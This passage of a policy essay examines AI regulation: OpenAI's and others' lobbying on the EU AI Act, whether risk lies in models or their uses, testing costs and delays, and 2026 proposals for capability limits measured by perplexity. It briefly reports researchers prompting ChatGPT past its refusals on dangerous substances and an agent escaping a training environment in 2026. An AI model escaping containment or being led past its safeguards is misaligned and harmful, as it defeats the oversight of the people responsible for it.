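A ceiling on open releases would be much harder to enforce. The AI Act applies to Chinese providers that offer models in the EU, and the Commission could press European hosts and cloud companies to drop a model that had not passed its tests. That would keep the model out of most hospitals and banks there, but an attacker could still download it from a site elsewhere. If only Western governments enforced a ceiling, they might also lose open models from their own companies and universities, while Chinese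 ones remained available. The committee already complains that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. A ceiling would therefore do far more good if China agreed to it, which may be possible, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

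## Developers' objections and the replies

Commercial developers such as OpenAI and Google usually keep their models' weights private, so they can monitor outputs and withdraw a faulty model. They could carry out most of the duties that a high-risk classification would impose. Many of these developers have argued that the duties belong to other companies or would take too much time and money.

### The lobbying record

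OpenAI began lobbying EU officials before it released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME magazine obtained from the Commission. Three OpenAI employees met officials in June 2022 and, according to the official record, worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper opposing this. It also recommended deleting an amendment that would have made text and image generators high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work.

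The Parliament left that amendment out in 2023. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI's paper was not necessarily the reason, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes and the amendment was a poor measure of danger anyway. OpenAI sounded much keener on regulation in public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. That same month, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he later withdrew the threat.

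On 30 June 2023, two weeks after the Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models, more than 150 executives published an open letter against them, *Artificial Intelligence* (Fortune, 2023). Many ran companies that would mainly use AI, such as Siemens, Renault and Carrefour, but Mistral's three founders and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed too. The signatories warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" but gave no figure. They also accepted that the law must enforce safety testing before new models are released, so the letter is poor evidence that European industry opposed testing as such. They wanted a law of broad principles, with an expert body to work out and keep revising the details. The final Act partly did this by leaving most of the detail to the Code of Practice.

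France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had been pressing for lighter rules. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted by Reuters (Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023)). Companies would have had to adopt a code but would at first have faced no sanctions for breaking it, according to Euractiv (2023). Ten days after the paper circulated, a group of AI experts warned the German government that a law that left out foundation models would be a historic failure. The negotiators kept the idea of a code but backed it with binding duties and fines.

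When the Code appeared in 2025, Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

In Australia the main dispute was over who would do the checking. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), the technology sector's main lobby group, opposed compulsory third-party audits in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024). It wanted companies with the necessary capacity to show compliance through their own internal processes. It argued that there were no agreed professional standards for AI auditors and no organisation to set or enforce them.

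The AIIA was right that qualified auditors were scarce, and the EU's Code has an exception for providers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. But few people will train as auditors while no law requires anyone to hire them. The shortage is a good reason to phase the audits in, starting with the few models that could do the most damage, rather than leave them out.

Two of the AIIA's other requests look weaker now than when it made them. It wanted the government to consider excluding AI used for cybersecurity from the high-risk class, because defenders need it. The same abilities make the hacking models of 2026 both useful to defenders and dangerous, so the exclusion could have exempted the models that most needed testing. The AIIA also wanted a system to count as high-risk only if it posed a clear and imminent threat of harm. An unreleased model would rarely meet that condition, and the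 proposal was meant to test models before release.

### Whether the danger lies in the model or its use

OpenAI told officials in 2022, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that people could use the model in high-risk ways. Germany, France and Italy made the same argument a year later. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, they thought that the risks came from applying AI systems and that the AI Act should regulate applications rather than the technology.

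Some academics agreed, including Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina who signed the June letter. They wanted rules for concrete high-risk applications instead of the pre-trained model. They still thought anti-discrimination rules might apply to developers directly, and they wanted to extend the EU's content moderation rules to large generative models, so that people could report harmful output and have somebody act on it. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) also favours rules for specific tasks until there is more evidence, because harm often arises when people interact with an AI and not while it is learning.

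The best evidence for this view is that most uses are harmless. The AIIA cited customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications. A full conformity assessment of a model that only answers questions about parcel deliveries would protect hardly anyone.

The usual reply is that regulators cannot sort a general-purpose model by use because it is not made for any particular use. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* makes this argument and adds that the number of people who adopt such models makes future risks hard to predict. *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) argues that putting the models in the AI Act's limited-risk category, as ordinary chatbots, would not be enough. In that category a provider mainly has to disclose that a machine wrote the answer, and a reader who knows this still cannot tell whether the answer is true. The same paper concedes that a high-risk label might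 hold back AI development in the EU.

Much of the disagreement goes away once harms are separated by who could prevent them. If a hospital's chatbot puts the wrong dose in a letter, the software firm can catch the error by checking doses against a database, and a pharmacist can catch it by reading the letter. In this case the danger depends on the product and the ward, as OpenAI argued. If a criminal asks a model directly for help breaking into a power company, there is no software firm or pharmacist in between, so only the model's provider can prevent the harm.

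GPT-3 could do little harm of the second kind, so OpenAI's position was reasonable in 2022. The company has since changed its position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), states the company's support for "mandatory, capability-based" safety regulation by the US federal government. A rule based on capability applies to a model however customers use it. But Lehane wants the regulation to cover only the most capable systems, which is compatible with the old argument that a model is not dangerous merely because it is general-purpose.

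OpenAI's paper also suggested that the company's precautions, such as refusing to generate images of specific people, were enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk class. But the assessment is how officials would find out whether the precautions work, so it has to come first. In March 2023 an OpenAI employee told the Commission that the company could adjust its AI to refuse to explain how to make dangerous substances. Researchers showed that the right prompts could get ChatGPT to explain it anyway. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". If the company already took the precautions it described, a legal minimum at that level would have required it to change little.

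### Uses that a provider cannot foresee

Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on the company that applies an AI to a high-risk use, because that company knows what it is building, while the model's developer would have to guess how the model would be used.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) makes the objection more generally. Product-safety law starts from a list of harms and works backwards to measures that prevent them. This suits a machine that fails in a few known ways, but a versatile model can cause too many kinds of harm to list. The draft Act also required training data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No developer could meet that requirement for a language model, since much of what people know is behind paywalls, protected by privacy law or not written down.

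Kretschmer and colleagues would rely mainly on liability, under which whoever caused the harm has to pay for it and correct the system. They divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to where the harm came from and how often the AI is deployed. They also distinguish changes in the world from deliberate changes to the data. If doctors revise the recommended dose of a drug, a model trained earlier will be out of date though nobody has done anything wrong. If somebody plants false doses on websites that a developer is likely to use for training, the developer needs defences against tampering. A firm that knows it may have to pay for harm has a reason to keep records of its data and learn how to retrain the model.

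Liability would be a useful addition to tests before release, but it cannot replace them. A court can order compensation for a wrong dose of medicine if the family can trace the error to the model, but no company could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic.

Supporters of regulation also think deployers are poorly placed to find faults. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, Mehtab Khan of Yale's Information Society Project gave the example of a model that produces music in the style of living artists. To find out whether it infringes copyright, an investigator has to check where the developer collected the music and on what licence terms. The maker of an app built on the model may not know this. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that regulating only application developers could give the companies involved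 a kind of plausible deniability.

Neither side's argument requires a provider to foresee every use. A provider can test for a fixed list of grave dangers without knowing who its customers are, and can tell them about the faults it has found. A deployer can then test the use it has chosen. About such uses, OpenAI sensibly argued in its 2022 paper that drafting exam questions for a teacher to select and edit should not count as high-risk merely because the work happens in a school. After OpenAI raised the matter, legislators added an exemption for systems that only assist a human decision. The exemption reduces the burden on deployers without changing what the model's provider has to test.

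### Models that change faster than their certificates

OpenAI also asked the EU to let providers make safety updates quickly, without a potentially lengthy official assessment first. The June letter similarly objected to a "rigid compliance logic" for a technology whose risks and uses were still largely unknown.

The figures support the developers' objection if every new version needs a full assessment. The EU's Code treats 20 working days, about a month, as an appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. A provider that updates its model monthly would finish testing each version just as the next one was ready. The wait could also harm patients. In the earlier example, products built on one model wrote ten letters a day with wrong doses. If the provider had to hold back a correction for 20 working days, or 28 calendar days, patients would receive about 280 more such letters.

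A law can let companies release urgent corrections immediately and require the tests afterwards. The exception would need limits, because a company could call almost any update a safety update. One workable limit is to exempt changes that only restrict the model, such as blocking questions about doses or switching off its internet access. Retraining would still need at least a short test first, because it may fix one fault and cause another. The EU's Code already exempts most routine updates from a full assessment.

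Developers have a stronger case about the standards. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, and the AIIA predicted in 2024 that the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could soon become obsolete. Falling compute requirements have since proved that prediction right. This is a good reason to keep test questions and compute figures out of a statute that takes years to amend, but it doesn't justify releasing models untested. The AIIA itself called testing a model's outputs the best way to judge its performance.

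### What an assessment would cost

The Commission published a cost estimate with its April 2021 proposal, drawing on a study it had commissioned. For an average high-risk system, assumed to be worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. The total would be 5% to 9% of the system's value.

A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, which the study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000. This cost is fixed, which explains why small firms worry more than large ones. At the upper figure, a firm with 100 products would pay €3,300 per product, while a firm with a single product worth €170,000 would pay nearly twice that amount.

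These figures don't apply well to general-purpose models. The estimate was for systems with one stated purpose. The 2021 proposal set no requirements for general-purpose models, so the estimate did not have to cover the tests that matter most for them, such as months of attempted misuse by specialists in biology or hacking. Training a very capable model also costs far more than €170,000.

Training the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 10,000 chips about six weeks, or 10 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $20 million. A full evaluation, estimated earlier at 240 person-days, would cost roughly $240,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day. The table applies the same assumptions to training runs of other sizes.

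| Training compute (operations) | Chip rental for the training run | Testing cost as a share of the rental |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | $110,000 | More than 200% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | $11 million | 2% |
| 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $20 million | 1.2% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | $110 million | 0.2% |

Both figures are too low. The rental cost leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, and the testing cost leaves out lawyers, outside evaluators and the safeguards that a bad result would require. But even if testing cost ten times as much, it would be only about 12% of the rental cost for the model in the example.

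The objection about fixed costs is sound if the rules cover every general-purpose model. At 10<sup>23</sup> operations, where the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, the tests would cost more than twice as much as the training run. The objection is weak for the systemic-risk class, because a company that can pay for the training can also pay for the tests.

It also conflicts with the argument that duties belong to deployers, who are often much smaller than the developer. If 1,000 firms built products on the model and each spent $10,000 looking for the faults it came with, they would spend $10 million in total, more than 40 times what the developer would have paid. They would also be working without the developer's access to the model.

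Waiting for a model to be tested probably costs a large developer more than paying the testers. If a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month, a delay of 20 working days costs about $90 million. The developer can shorten the delay by testing unfinished versions towards the end of training, but it still needs some time to test the final one. Companies have accepted such costs when they were worried enough. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and described the pause as a "real competitive cost". A rule that made every leading developer wait would at least remove that disadvantage for the cautious ones.

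### Overlapping rules and releases elsewhere

The executives who signed the June letter predicted that heavy regulation would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. A milder warning is that companies will stay but release their models in Europe later, or not at all.

Some AI releases have been delayed in the EU, but the best-known delays arose over personal data rather than required testing. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked questions about privacy. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and at the time it was in a dispute with regulators over training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

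Both cases show that European law can delay a release, but neither can show the effect of the Act's testing duties, which began only in August 2025. Researchers could measure that effect by comparing release dates in the EU and Switzerland for models above and below the threshold, before and after the duties began. The clearest case so far of a government keeping a finished model from its customers is an American one, the 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

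The complaint about overlapping rules is easier to support. From January 2027, a developer whose agent breaks into another company's systems will have to check the reporting rules of the EU, California and New York. Before a release, a developer might give the US government its 30 days and then spend 20 working days on European evaluations, for a total of about 58 days. Doing both at the same time would take 30 days.

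The AIIA asked Australia to align its conformity assessments with those of the EU and Canada and with international standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, similarly calls for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures. Shared standards would avoid a lot of duplicated work with little loss of safety. Governments could accept the same test records but set different limits, much as two countries can use the same laboratory report on a drug pump but permit different dosing errors.

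In the United States, the overlap has become an argument about *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint OpenAI published that June, found that the company had specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors a federal scheme would need. If Congress enacted preemption first, state laws could disappear before anything replaced them.

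Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues, by contrast, that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. By September OpenAI had moved closer to this position. Lehane wrote that states should keep passing laws until Congress acts, and should converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt nationwide.

### Developers who want binding rules

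Several of the companies that fought binding rules in 2023 have since accepted some of them. The European Commission lists Mistral and Aleph Alpha as signatories of the whole Code of Practice. Signing commits a small developer to little on safety, because the safety chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. xAI signed only that chapter, which suggests that it objected more to the rules on copyright and transparency than to the tests.

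Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than any other large developer. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do under the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The aircraft comparison has the same weakness as the infusion pump comparison, since inspectors know what an aircraft is for. But it commits Anthropic to accepting that a government may stop a release.

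OpenAI has changed its position the most. It resisted a high-risk label in 2022, but in September 2026 it endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent organisations for assessing AI risks and another to set standards for AI auditors. The AIIA had found these institutions missing. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills and said it had changed its position because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into.

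Self-interest may still influence these proposals. Lehane wants frontier safety duties to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", which protects small developers but also leaves the leading companies with the most influence over how officials write the rules. A company facing lawsuits and embarrassing break-ins also has its own reasons to prefer one federal standard. Neither point makes the proposals wrong, but both give legislators reason to judge the proposals by what they would require.

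In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability itself, which the Act does not contain. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first suggested the idea. A week later Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, took it up in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

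The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, a way of expressing the loss after the first stage of training. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that a model gave to the i-th token of a text before seeing it. Over n tokens, the loss L is the average of −ln p<sub>i</sub>, and

perplexity = e<sup>L</sup>

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven or eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a figure that developers agree not to go below. For their scores to be comparable, they would have to use the same text and either divide it into tokens in the same way or correct for the difference.

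Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Both companies want to prevent AI systems from building ever more capable successors without human oversight. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. However, Kaplan wrote that using loss as the basis for a limit has three drawbacks, which a complete scheme would need to mitigate. The two companies therefore agree more on limiting capability than on how to measure it.

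OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it also has not explained who would check that companies respect the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. In that form, the plan resembles the codes without sanctions that France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023, although its subject is far more ambitious.

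Anthropic has partly answered the question of who would check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in the autumn, it said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of AI research done by AI. Evaluators with that much access could tell whether a company had crossed an agreed limit, but the company can ask them to leave unless a law gives them the right to be there.
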